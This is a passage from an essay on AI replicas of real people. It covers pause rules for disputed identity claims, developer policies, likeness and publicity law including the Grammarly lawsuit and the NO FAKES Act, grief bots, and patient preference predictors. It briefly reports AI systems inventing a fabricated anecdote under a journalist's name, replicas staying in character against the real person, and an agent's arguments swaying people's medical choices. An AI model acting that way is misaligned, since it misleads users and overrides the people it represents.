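If the replica shut down completely when asked to stop, Tom could hide the form with one sentence. Under the graded response, the replica stops predicting Maya's opinions and speaking as her, but it can still give Daniel the form, because the form doesn't depend on what Maya thinks today. It also posts a note that an unconfirmed account asked it to stop and messages Maya's usual account, which draws attention to Tom.

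Tom could still keep the replica quiet for weeks if every new claim restarted the pause. To prevent this, the builder could end the pause once Maya denies the claim from her account, and then require proof before pausing again in the same channel. If Maya doesn't answer, and she commissioned the replica herself, the pause could end after a day or two, since she has a login and other ways to stop the replica.

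A replica made without permission needs a different rule. The person it copies may have no account, and an automatic restart would overrule her just because the builder hadn't checked his messages. The replica should stay paused in her conversation until he has investigated. If the claimant gives him a credible way to confirm the claim, he should also look into it before letting the replica continue with everyone else. A few malicious complaints would then take up some of his time, which seems reasonable given that he copied someone without asking.

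Deleting a replica needs more protection than pausing it. Sadki plans to give Watkins a single instruction that deletes her replica. If it works for anyone who types it into the Slack channel, a hoaxer, or a colleague who copies the line by mistake, could destroy the replica and the logs Watkins might need. The instruction should work only from her account, and the software could stop the replica at once but wait a day before erasing anything.

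The graded response does not stop every hoax. If Tom used Maya's unlocked laptop, the replica would have good evidence that she was there, even though she wasn't. The most serious requests therefore need a second check, even when they come from the right account.

### What developers' rules cover

Published rules deal mostly with whether a replica deceives its users, and much less with what it should do when the person it replicates is present.

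OpenAI's customers have to follow its usage policies, which include a clause against using the models to impersonate another person inappropriately, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The clause seems to allow replicas made with consent, but it doesn't define "inappropriately". OpenAI enforces these policies mainly by acting against accounts, so anyone with a complaint has to take it to the company rather than to the replica.

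The *Model Spec* is stricter about voices. A model that can speak should use only the preset voice that the user or developer selected, and developers cannot override this rule. A builder who wants the original person's voice has to get it from other software, as Hoffman did with ElevenLabs.

By default, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users or third parties, but a developer can explicitly instruct a model otherwise. In one example, a company doesn't want users to know that its assistant runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves of the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred," which still discloses that Fred is a bot. OpenAI says that using a model's output to mislead people may still break its usage policies.

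The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions, which matters more when the person being imitated is present. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and the person being imitated has no separate rank. Suppose Daniel has built a replica of Maya and told it to stay in character whatever users say. Maya joins as a user and tells it to stop. Daniel's instruction would ordinarily outrank hers, even if she had proved she was Maya. OpenAI asks models to consider, when interpreting an instruction, what third parties would plausibly want. That might lead a careful model to stop, but Maya can't rely on it. Checking her identity therefore achieves little unless a rule specifies what the replica should do once it has confirmed who she is.

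These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, with new guidance on teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and being clear about a model's limits. They mention no change concerning people whom a model imitates. The guidance on unsupported premises might apply, since the claim "I am Maya" is unsupported until somebody checks it.

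*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives more specific instructions for replicas. It describes a prototype virtual town in which people's digital twins chat with users and take on simulated jobs. The digital-twin template instructs the model to play the person's approved profile "while avoiding claims that you are the real person". Another template, for dialogue in a persona, instructs the model not to claim a real-world identity beyond the information it has received, and to answer truthfully if someone asks whether it is an AI. The paper describes both requirements as features of its templates generally, but the digital-twin template does not require a truthful answer about being an AI unless a builder adds that rule in the space for safety constraints.

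Neither template covers messages from the person being replicated. Each gives the model a profile and a message but has no field for the sender. If Maya wrote to her own twin, a twin that followed its instructions perfectly would tell her that it wasn't the real Maya, and might then explain her own views to her.

For any real deployment, Lin and colleagues would require explicit consent, disclosure that the twin is an AI, and ways for users to inspect and correct what the system has inferred, opt out and delete it. Giving these controls to users works in their town, where the system builds a twin from the user's own profile and conversations, so the user and the original are normally the same person. It would not help someone whose colleague had uploaded her messages, because the colleague would be the user.

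A builder could adapt one part of Lin and colleagues' system, a risk monitor that looks for signs of manipulation, including "identity inconsistency", and can request further verification before the conversation continues. They tested it on 730 scam reports, asking models to name the psychological techniques in each. GPT-5.4 identified the complete set in 39.9% of reports with the monitor, compared with 39.0% without it. Recognising a scammer's techniques in a written report is also a different task from recognising a person, and they warn against using the system to verify identity.

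Inconsistency with a person's profile would be a poor test of identity. Maya's profile lists June, so she contradicts it when she writes that she wants September, while an impostor who has studied the profile would ask for June.

Builders also have reasons to make replicas harder to interrupt. Language models tend to drift out of a role in long conversations, and Lin and colleagues counter this by refreshing the model's notes on its persona every ten turns. Over 100-turn conversations with eight fictional characters, this raised an AI judge's score for staying in character from 3.88 to 4.72 out of 5. This helps with fictional characters, but a replica trained to maximise such a score might stay in character even when the real person asked it to stop.

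## What likeness law lets the person demand

If Daniel has told a replica of Maya to stay in character whatever she types, no developer's rule reliably makes it follow her requests, so she may have to turn to the law. Likeness laws mostly protect what others recognise a person by, such as her name, face and voice. They give her much less control over a copy of her judgement or working habits, which is mainly what a text replica offers.

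### Permission to use a name, face or voice

In the United States, the main protection is the right of publicity. *Is This Real*, a September 2026 guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes it as protection against unauthorised commercial use of someone's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. The right comes from state law, so it varies by state.

California's Civil Code makes people liable for damages if they knowingly use someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in a product, or to advertise or sell one, without prior consent. New York's Civil Rights Law requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade. The person can ask a court to stop an unauthorized use and can sue for damages, which a jury may increase if the defendant acted knowingly.

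People don't have to be famous to use these laws. Spokeo, a people-search website, advertised its subscriptions with partly redacted profiles of ordinary people. A federal court in California allowed their claims to go ahead and rejected Spokeo's argument that it was protected by section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content (Tushnet, 2022, *Unjust enrichment/misappropriation is Article III harm*). In *Martinez v. ZoomInfo Technologies Inc. Order Denying MTD* (2022), another court refused to dismiss a similar claim against a company that argued its use of the plaintiff's persona was "newsworthy". Both rulings came early in the cases, so they don't show that such claims will succeed.

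California's courts also recognise a common-law right that is broader than the statute. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court considered an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a game-show board, an obvious reference to the presenter Vanna White. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute, but that the advertisement could still have violated her common-law right by using her identity. Using a replica that everyone recognises as Maya to sell something might therefore infringe her rights, even if the replica doesn't carry her name.

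Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices as well as recordings of real ones. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission, so a singer there can sue the maker of a cloning tool as well as the person who used it.

Most of these rights depend on commercial use. Furmansky built his Perel chatbot to get himself through a break-up, which doesn't look like advertising or trade. If he had charged other people to use it, Perel would have had a much better claim.

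### The Grammarly lawsuit

In March 2026, Casey Newton revealed that Grammarly was selling AI advice under his name. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, learned from his article that she was also one of the product's "experts". On 11 March, two days after the article appeared, she filed a proposed class action in New York against Superhuman, Grammarly's owner.

The complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) describes software that reviewed drafts for subscribers who paid $12 a month. When someone submitted a draft, the software displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short description of her career. Comments under her name, such as "Lead with personal stake", appeared beside particular passages. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by her, and a button that inserted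 sample text into the draft.

Some of that text was worse than bland. *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (Angwin, 2026) describes a suggestion for a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' information to Facebook. The software proposed replacing the first sentence with an anecdote about a patient called Laura, whom it had invented. A reporter who accepted the suggestion would have published a fabrication, apparently on the advice of an editor who would never have given it.

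Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, announced on the day of the lawsuit that the company was disabling the feature. He told Times Higher Education (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, 2026) that the announcement came before the filing and that the feature had been used very little. He apologised, but called the legal claims "without merit". *Grammarly Sued Over AI Feature That Used Real Experts’ Names Without Consent* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mehrotra still wants to rebuild the feature and give experts more control over how it represents them.

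Superhuman's defence, as far as Mehrotra has explained it, is that the software drew on public information and offered suggestions inspired by published work. Claim Depot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists’ names without consent* also quotes a disclaimer in the product's documentation that references to experts did not indicate any "endorsement by the referenced expert".

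John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that this position was "garbage", because Grammarly was using scholars' names to make its feedback more credible. Kaag has his own chatbot on Thoreau's *Walden*. He recorded 30 hours of commentary for it under contract, and it quotes him word for word.

Angwin makes three claims under California's common-law right, California's Civil Code and New York's Civil Rights Law. Her fourth claim, made as an alternative, is for unjust enrichment, meaning that Superhuman kept money it should in fairness give up. For the common-law claim, she has to show that Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. She does not have to show that anyone believed she wrote the comments, so the disclaimer and the word "inspired" are a weaker defense to this claim than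 they would be to a claim of deception.

Superhuman could make a better argument by comparing its product to a writing textbook. A textbook's author may tell readers to cut adverbs because Stephen King recommends it, and may sell the book without paying King. But that author is reporting advice King gave, while Grammarly generated new advice and put people's names on it. Angwin stresses this difference, which also separates a replica that quotes Maya's old note from one that composes an opinion for her. A court could still decide that labelling a suggestion as inspired by someone's published work is closer to the textbook.

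*Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, treats the case as a warning to product designers because the identities had become part of what Grammarly was selling. A designer could avoid most of the risk by removing the names. If the software had attributed the same comments to "an investigative journalist", Angwin would have had little to sue over, even if the software had derived them from her articles.

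If she wins, the award is hard to predict. California's statute allows a minimum of $750 per person, so a hypothetical class of 500 people would get $375,000. Superhuman reportedly earns $700 million a year, so a share of its profits would be worth much more to the class. But Expert Review was one feature in a larger subscription, and if few people used it, Superhuman can argue that little of the profit came from it.

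The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. In June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) still listed only the original filing, and no court had ruled on Superhuman's defence. If the judge certifies the class, everyone affected will join it automatically. Many may not know they are affected, because there is no public list of the experts. Angwin hopes to obtain one through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

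She has asked the court for money and for an order forbidding further violations, but not for a record of what the software told people in her name. Such a record would matter more to Maya than damages, because without it she could not correct what Daniel and Priya now believe.

### Limits on what a contract can give away

People who agree to a replica may sign away more than they realise. California's AB 2602, which took effect in January 2025, covers contracts for personal or professional services. It makes a clause unenforceable if the clause lets a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. New York adopted a very similar rule.

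Suppose a California company employs Maya under a contract that lets it "use her likeness by any technology". If she signed without advice, the company could not rely on that clause to have a video replica run her training sessions. It could rely on a clause that named those sessions as a use of the replica, even if she had felt unable to refuse it.

These rules cover only realistic voices and likenesses, as Binker Cosen (2026) shows in *Illusions of Control*. New York's definition requires a simulation so close that a layperson could not readily tell it from the real voice or likeness, and California and Illinois also emphasise realism. Legislators were thinking of fraud and of film studios replacing actors. Binker Cosen proposes a broader definition that includes systems that reproduce someone's behaviour or expressive style, as a skill file does.

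She also doubts that a right to withdraw consent is worth much in practice. On a typical commercial platform, deleting a replica deletes only the model attached to one account. The company may already have used the recordings to train other models, which the person cannot inspect. A court could order the company to open its systems, but usually only after the lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, which is difficult without evidence from inside the company.

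### The NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill in the US Senate, would give everyone a federal right, the first of its kind, to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. People could license this right during their lifetime but not sell it outright. A licence from a living adult could last no more than ten years, and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Licences governed by a union agreement on replicas would be exempt from these limits.

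The bill limits a licence to ten years but includes no right to cancel it early, so a person who changed her mind could end it only if the contract allowed. Recordings made under the licence could stay in use after it ended, on the licence's terms. This makes sense for a finished film, but it is less clear how it would apply to a replica that generates new speech every day. A company might argue that the whole system was an authorised use that could continue. A court should probably reject that argument, since otherwise the ten-year limit would achieve very little.

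To have an unauthorised replica removed from an online platform, the person would send a signed notice to the platform's registered agent, identifying the material and stating in good faith that it was unauthorised. The platform would have to remove it as soon as feasible. Sites that host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the replica's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. This would help people like Li Yao, the video editor who keeps reporting advertisements in her cloned voice, but only against exact or near-exact copies. An advertisement that used the same voice to read a new script would have a different fingerprint.

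The person who posted the material could object. The platform could then restore it after at least 14 days unless the original had sued.

An individual who broke the law would owe at least $5,000 for each work that contained the replica, and a company other than an online service would owe $25,000. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. In each case, the person replicated could instead claim her actual losses plus the violator's profits, if that total were higher. Ten unauthorised video clips would cost an ordinary company at least $250,000. The sum is much harder to work out for a replica that holds 10,000 live conversations, because the bill doesn't specify whether each conversation is a separate work.

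Someone who published an unauthorised replica could not escape liability by labelling it AI-generated or unauthorised. Kirkpatrick takes the same view of labels.

The bill covers only highly realistic voices and images, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that imitates only Maya's writing. It also applies only when someone makes a replica available to the public. If Daniel gave her replica a perfect copy of her voice but used it only in the team's channel, she would probably have no claim under the bill.

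Congress had not passed the NO FAKES Act by November 2026. Its sponsors introduced this version in May, the fourth time the proposal had appeared in about three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). In late August, BillTrack50 (2026) listed the bill's last action as its placement on the Senate calendar on 24 June. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

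If it becomes law, it will override some state claims about replicas in expressive works, but not claims that already existed on 2 January 2025. The ELVIS Act will therefore survive, as will the Californian and New York rules on contracts, which took effect one day before that date.

### The free-speech objection

Critics object that a right to control one's likeness can let a person control what others say. A politician could have a satirical video removed because it looked and sounded like him, and a company could threaten a documentary maker who had re-created an executive's speech. Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns at the committee's June meeting, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026).

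The bill would exempt news, documentaries and biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, but not if the replica is sexually explicit. A documentary would lose the exemption if it gave the false impression that the person had taken part. Accredited non-profit educational institutions would also be exempt when they had no commercial purpose, so a lecturer at one who wanted his students to argue with a replica of a living philosopher could give it her voice even if she objected.

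The removal procedure is harder to defend. The person depicted can have a video taken down with a signature and a statement of good faith, while a comedian who wants it restored needs a notarized signature and must agree to be sued in federal court. The platform risks $25,000 or more for wrongly leaving the video up, but very little for wrongly removing it. The bill reduces a platform's liability if it reasonably believed that something was not a digital replica. It doesn't clearly do so in the case that matters most to satirists, when a platform mistakenly but reasonably believed that a realistic replica was parody.

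Supporters can point to the penalty of at least $25,000 for each false notice, which also covers notices sent without considering in good faith whether an exception applied. That should deter some politicians from sending them. But a comedian would have to prove the violation in court, probably long after the joke had stopped being topical.

Courts already weigh these interests in publicity cases. Kyland Young, a reality-television performer, sued the maker of Reface, an app that puts users' faces onto pictures of celebrities. As Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) explains, the company argued that copyright law overrode his claim and that its use of his image was transformative, meaning it had turned the image into something new. The Fashion Law's *AI-Powered Face Swap App Can’t Escape Star’s Right of Publicity Suit* reports that the court sided with Young and let the case continue.

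Netflix won a similar argument over a cartoon character that resembled the drag performer Vicky Vox. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* reports that the character appeared for less than a minute in one episode, and that the court found the series did not get its value mainly from the resemblance. A chatbot that people use mainly because it imitates Esther Perel would do badly on that test, though a novel in which a character consults an imaginary Perel would do much better.

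The objection therefore applies strongly to broad removal powers but only weakly to Angwin's lawsuit, because Superhuman was not commenting on her work or making fun of it. If a court decides that a company cannot sell invented advice under her name, people will still be free to criticise her, quote her and teach from her articles.

### Labels and permission in other countries

The European Union's AI Act focuses on disclosure. Under Article 50, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems that interact with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical works. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in generated content. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers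 of systems already on the market more time to add these marks.

Article 50 entitles Daniel to know that the replica is software, but it does not require anyone to ask Maya's permission. As Binker Cosen notes, the Act's definition of a deepfake depends on whether the content would falsely appear authentic. The definition covers images, audio and video, so a text replica only has to meet the general duty to identify itself as an AI.

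In 2025 Denmark's government proposed amending its copyright law to let people object when somebody published a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without their consent, whether or not the imitation was labelled or made money. The proposal made exceptions for satire, parody and social criticism. Like the American bill, it targeted publication, so it would have done little about a replica used only inside a company.

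China has rules on consent and labelling. Its Civil Code protects people's portraits and voices, and its 2023 rules on synthetic media require services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get the separate consent of the person concerned. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor whose recordings were used in an AI voice product. The company that supplied the recordings owned their copyright, but the court held that this did not give it the right to allow an AI version of her voice. The same reasoning would help Li Yao if her former employer argued that it owned everything she recorded at work.

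In April 2026 China's internet regulator published draft rules on digital humans. They would require prominent labels and ban both building a digital human from another person's information without consent and using digital humans to get past identity checks.

Britain has no general right to control one's image. In 2015 Rihanna stopped a retailer from selling T-shirts with her photograph, but only by showing, under the law of passing off, that buyers were likely to think she had approved the shirts. In November 2026 leading British actors signed an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, asking for "personality rights". The Russian film journalist Влад аналитик, in *Цифровые клоны вне закона* ("Digital Clones Outside the Law"), names Judi Dench, Ian McKellen, Olivia Colman and Kate Winslet among the signatories. He also reports that the head of the talent agency CAA had urged Congress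 to pass the NO FAKES Act less than two weeks earlier.

British law gives the actors some protection through passing off and data protection law, so his claim that it gives them none goes too far. But passing off works best for people whose endorsement has a market value. Dench could probably show that the public would take an advertisement featuring her replica as her endorsement, whereas Maya has never endorsed anything.

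### Employees and the "rights mirage"

Chen argues in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning* that employees like Maya face a "rights mirage", in which several areas of law seem to protect them from being copied but none gives them meaningful control.

Suppose Maya's company builds a replica from her emails, with no voice or picture, and calls it "Launch Assistant". Copyright is unlikely to help her, because the company usually owns what she wrote at work. Trade secret law lets her take her general skills to another job but doesn't stop the company from keeping a copy of them. Privacy law, in Chen's account, applies only to narrow kinds of intrusive collection. The right of publicity rarely covers someone's ordinary working identity, and this replica doesn't use her name. Her employment contract may permit all of this, which Chen describes as converting unequal power into formal consent.

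The argument is persuasive for the United States, where employees have few general rights over data about them. It is less persuasive in Europe, where data protection law covers Maya's emails whether or not anyone recognises her voice. European regulators also tend to doubt that employees can consent freely, so a signature alone may not count as valid consent. Chen calls data protection fragmented and uneven, which is fair for a company with staff in several countries.

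Chen would not ban these replicas, but he proposes notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation, and some collective control. He also argues that employers have a selfish reason to accept such rules, because people who expect their employer to copy them may share less of what they know. The popularity of the "anti-distillation" tool in China suggests that some might.

Bargaining seems the most promising of these proposals for people like Maya. An employee who refuses on her own can lose her job, but a union can negotiate terms for everyone, as actors' unions have done with film studios. An agreement could also cover matters that no likeness law addresses, such as whether a replica must stop answering when the employee joins the channel.

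### Who answers for what a replica says

Suppose Maya's replica tells a supplier that the company will pay £10,000 for extra testing. Software can't be a party to a contract, so the supplier will seek payment from the company. American law on electronic transactions allows a program to form a contract even if no human reviewed its actions, and agency law can bind a company that has led others to reasonably believe someone is authorized to act for it. Giving the replica Maya's name, photograph and job title would help the supplier show that the company had done so. Maya would not normally owe the money, because if she acted at all, she acted for her employer.

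Companies are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about C$650. If Klarna's replica of its chief executive promised a refund, the company would probably be liable too, and the familiar voice would make it more reasonable for the caller to believe the promise.

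If Maya is in the channel and says nothing when the replica promises the £10,000, the supplier can argue that she approved it, since people with authority are expected to object when someone makes an unauthorised promise in front of them. The supplier cannot argue this if Daniel built the replica without her knowledge and she has never seen the channel. When she is present, she therefore has a legal reason to interrupt her replica, as well as a personal one. If the replica stopped making commitments when she arrived, she would not have to watch every message.

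Defamation is less predictable. If the replica falsely tells a customer that Tom stole from the company, Tom's best claim is probably against the company, which ran the system and delivered the statement. Maya might share the blame if she knew the replica was making this accusation and left it running. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host who sued because ChatGPT had falsely said he was accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors, and the journalist who received the statement had not believed it. A company could not count on the same result if its replica spoke in the voice of a manager the customer trusted.

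A replica can also defame its original by attributing a damaging statement to her. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a made-up quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes the meaning of what someone said. The invented story about Laura could be damaging because readers would think less of a journalist who recommended fabrication. Angwin's complaint did not include a defamation claim. To win one, she would have to show that somebody reasonably took the advice as hers, which Grammarly's "inspired by" wording makes harder.

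### Rights against the operator, not the replica

These likeness laws govern whether someone may make, sell or publish a replica, and none of them sets out how it must behave when the person it copies speaks to it. Once Maya has given valid permission, they don't require the replica to accept her corrections, stop saying "I" or leave a question for her to answer.

In Europe, data protection law comes closest, and Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, Maya can ask whoever runs the replica to give her a copy of the personal data it uses and to correct anything inaccurate. If the operator relies on her consent, she can withdraw it, and she can often then have the data erased. The operator may ask for more proof of her identity if it has reasonable doubts, as it may with any other claimant. These rights don't apply if a friend built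 the replica purely for private use.

Correction rights are easier to apply to facts than to opinions. If the replica's file gives the wrong date for a signature, the company has to correct it. If the replica has inferred that Maya avoids conflict, the company may answer that this is an opinion rather than an inaccurate fact. If her April note favoured June, the record of it is accurate, although the company might have to add that she has since chosen September.

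Maya can also ask the company to restrict its use of data while it checks their accuracy. This is the closest these laws come to a duty to pause, and it resembles the replica that stops guessing while somebody confirms who she is. But she has to send the request to the company, and a message to the replica may not reach anyone who can act on it. The company must respond without undue delay, but that can still mean up to a month, during which the replica could answer many of Daniel's questions.

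## Patients and the dying: when the person cannot speak or is not asked

Maya can wait a month while her company considers a correction, but a dying man may not live that long. After his death, the European data protection rules no longer cover him, though individual countries may add their own. He also can't correct his replica by then, so telling it to defer to him is of little use. The same problem arises with living patients who are unconscious or confused. Doctors may also consult a model of a patient who could have answered for himself.

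### Grief bots made before a death

A grief bot is a replica that people talk to after the person it copies has died. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) reports that start-ups build them from emails, photographs and voice recordings, so the dead person need not have taken part. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined the public pages of 93 services, including conversational bots, online memorials and pet tributes. Only 14 prominently featured people recording or creating something of themselves while alive.

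John Vlahos and Michael Bommer both helped make replicas of themselves after learning that they were terminally ill. Vlahos's son James recorded about twelve hour-long interviews with him and used the transcripts, about 200 pages in all, to write the Dadbot. It matched what a user typed against patterns and replied with lines James had scripted or with his father's own stories, jokes and songs. Bommer recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could synthesise his voice, and he answered questions about his life and views. His bot composes new replies, partly with outside language models.

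Both men helped to make their bots, and Bommer spoke about his in public. But Shi and DiFranzo don't mention either man correcting or rejecting any of his bot's answers. Taking part is good evidence that someone wanted a bot to exist, but weaker evidence that he would stand by what it says. This difference matters more for Bommer than for John Vlahos, because the Dadbot's most characteristic lines were things Vlahos had said.

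Testing the bot would narrow the gap but not close it. Suppose a man puts 60 questions to a bot like Bommer's and approves every answer. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for trials with no failures, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. At that rate, a family that asked it 20 questions a week might get about one wrong answer a week. The estimate also holds only for the same model and for questions like the ones he tried, and his widow may ask something he never thought to test, such as whether he would mind her selling the house.

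His approval therefore gives his family permission to run the bot, but it doesn't make the bot's new sentences his. If the company replaces the underlying model, even the permission is doubtful, since he never tried the new version. A bot that only repeats the person's own words, as Fredbot does, has less of this problem. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes two such services, HereAfter AI and StoryFile, which select from the person's recordings but can still pick the wrong clip.

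His refusals should last longer than his approvals. If he told the bot never to discuss his first marriage, his children may want to lift the ban, but they can't give permission on his behalf. Honouring a refusal also doesn't require anyone to guess what he would have thought of a new sentence. Shi and DiFranzo cite a proposal by Harbinja and colleagues for an enforceable "do not bot me" clause, which would let people refuse to be replicated at all. His family should still be able to correct factual errors, such as a birth date that his birth certificate contradicts.

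Shi and DiFranzo argue that consent can authorise a bot at first but isn't enough to keep it authorised, because the bot later passes to relatives, changes models and draws on records that other people share. They want every service to record who authorised what and let affected people ask for a review, without giving each of them a veto. Bommer's case shows why relatives need a say, because he could authorise a bot that spoke to his wife but couldn't commit her to listening. According to a German report that Shi and DiFranzo cite, the bot would belong to her, and she could delete it. She was unsure whether she would use it.

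Few services seem ready for such requests. Public information about how to object was missing or vague for 82 of the 93 services, and information about deleting or exporting the material for 77. One person did most of the coding, which covered only public pages. Some services may handle complaints well in private, but a sister without an account would have no way of knowing that.

Someone also has to decide when the bot should stop. Barnhart, Comerci and Braun (2025), in *Bytes the Dust*, suggest that the answer may depend on whether it was a stand-in for the person or an extension of them. A stand-in that answered a man's work emails is no longer needed once he dies, but a family who think of the bot as part of him will need a stronger reason to delete it. The easiest solution is to ask him for an end date. Dennett in effect gave one when he agreed to a model on condition that it did not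 outlive him. Relatives could also hold a company to that date. *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy* warns that companies may exploit replicas of the dead commercially, and they have little reason to switch off a bot that earns a monthly fee.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

A wrong answer from a patient's AI replica could help to end the patient's life, a graver harm than the distress a grief bot may cause a family. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops. She survives with severe brain damage, and six months later she still depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

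Relatives in this position are usually supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. But *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases.

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. A developer would fine-tune a language model on S's emails, posts and health records, and ideally on questionnaires or choice exercises she completed while well. Training could repeat the medical material more often than her shopping history to give the medical material more influence. Her doctors could then ask the model whether she would want tube feeding. The model would also estimate how sure she would have been and how she would have wanted others to decide. For example, she might have cared more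 about her husband having a say than about the treatment itself.

Nobody had finished and tested such a system by April 2026, when the proposers answered their critics. In their reply, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they point to a simpler prototype by Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025). *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The team built one model from demographic facts, one from the sort of data found in health records, and one with more information about individual preferences. All three predicted the participants' choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

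The proposers hope that a P4 built from interviews could reach about 85%, which they say would be much better than most relatives. But 85% is the normalised score from Park and colleagues' 2024 study. The raw score was 69%, about the same as the relatives' score in the review, though on different questions.

Researchers also cannot check a P4's answer with an unconscious patient, so they can only test it on people who can still answer. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* with 15 people aged 40 or over. Each trained an AI agent to act for them, using GPT-4o and a list of their values. They then worked through five scenarios about resuscitation, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, making their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons.

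Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite. The agent therefore matched their first choices in only 56 cases (75%). In almost half of the other 19, participants switched to the agent's choice.

Some participants may have found the agent's reasons good, while others may have given in to a fluent argument. The numbers don't distinguish the two groups. One participant felt no pressure and complained that the agent "just followed what I want". People who train a proxy while they are well would be sensible to keep their first answer alongside the revised one, with the reason for the change. Otherwise the proxy may seem accurate partly because the person's views have moved towards its answers.

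Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. If S once wrote to a friend that she would hate to be kept alive by a tube, her doctors should read the message. If she never wrote anything relevant, the P4 will answer with what people in general tend to say, in words that sound like hers. Marchegiani would instead have software search her files and present her own statements for and against the treatment, with the date and context of each, so that doctors could see whether she was joking or was 17 at the time.

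This argument leaves out the cases in between. S may have written nothing about feeding tubes but a good deal about her grandmother's last year, her faith and what she found unbearable in hospital. A model might combine these weak clues better than her exhausted husband could. But nobody could check how it had combined them, and a search of her writing would also find the letters about her grandmother. For a decision this serious, I expect most families would be better off reading the letters.

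### When capacity comes and goes

A patient has capacity if she can understand a decision, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Funer and Hempeler report that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when an important decision comes up. Delirium, a stroke or mental illness may take capacity away only temporarily. Under the usual rule for adults, as stated in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, the patient's own wishes guide her care while she has capacity, and substituted judgment begins only when she loses it. For a patient who has lost capacity, Funer and Hempeler rank wishes she expressed earlier above wishes that others infer, and put a judgement about her best interests last.

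Suppose Ruth, who is 74, has failing kidneys and an infection that leaves her confused most nights. Based mainly on letters she wrote while her brother was on dialysis, her hospital's P4 gives a 70% chance that she would refuse it. On Tuesday morning she is clear-headed. She can explain what dialysis involves and what will happen without it, and she says she wants it because her granddaughter is getting married in the spring.

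Her doctor should start dialysis. The P4 estimates what Ruth would choose if she could, and she has just chosen.

The danger is that somebody will take the mismatch as a sign that she is still confused. It is very weak evidence of that. Suppose her doctor was 90% sure that she had capacity. A prediction with a 70% chance of being right will contradict a capable patient 30% of the time. If a confused patient's answers were no better than a coin toss, it would contradict her 50% of the time. The chance that Ruth has capacity, given the contradiction, is then:

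(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 84%

The doctor's confidence should fall only from 90% to 84%, and the doctor would learn far more from talking with Ruth for a few minutes. Capable patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody could have predicted.

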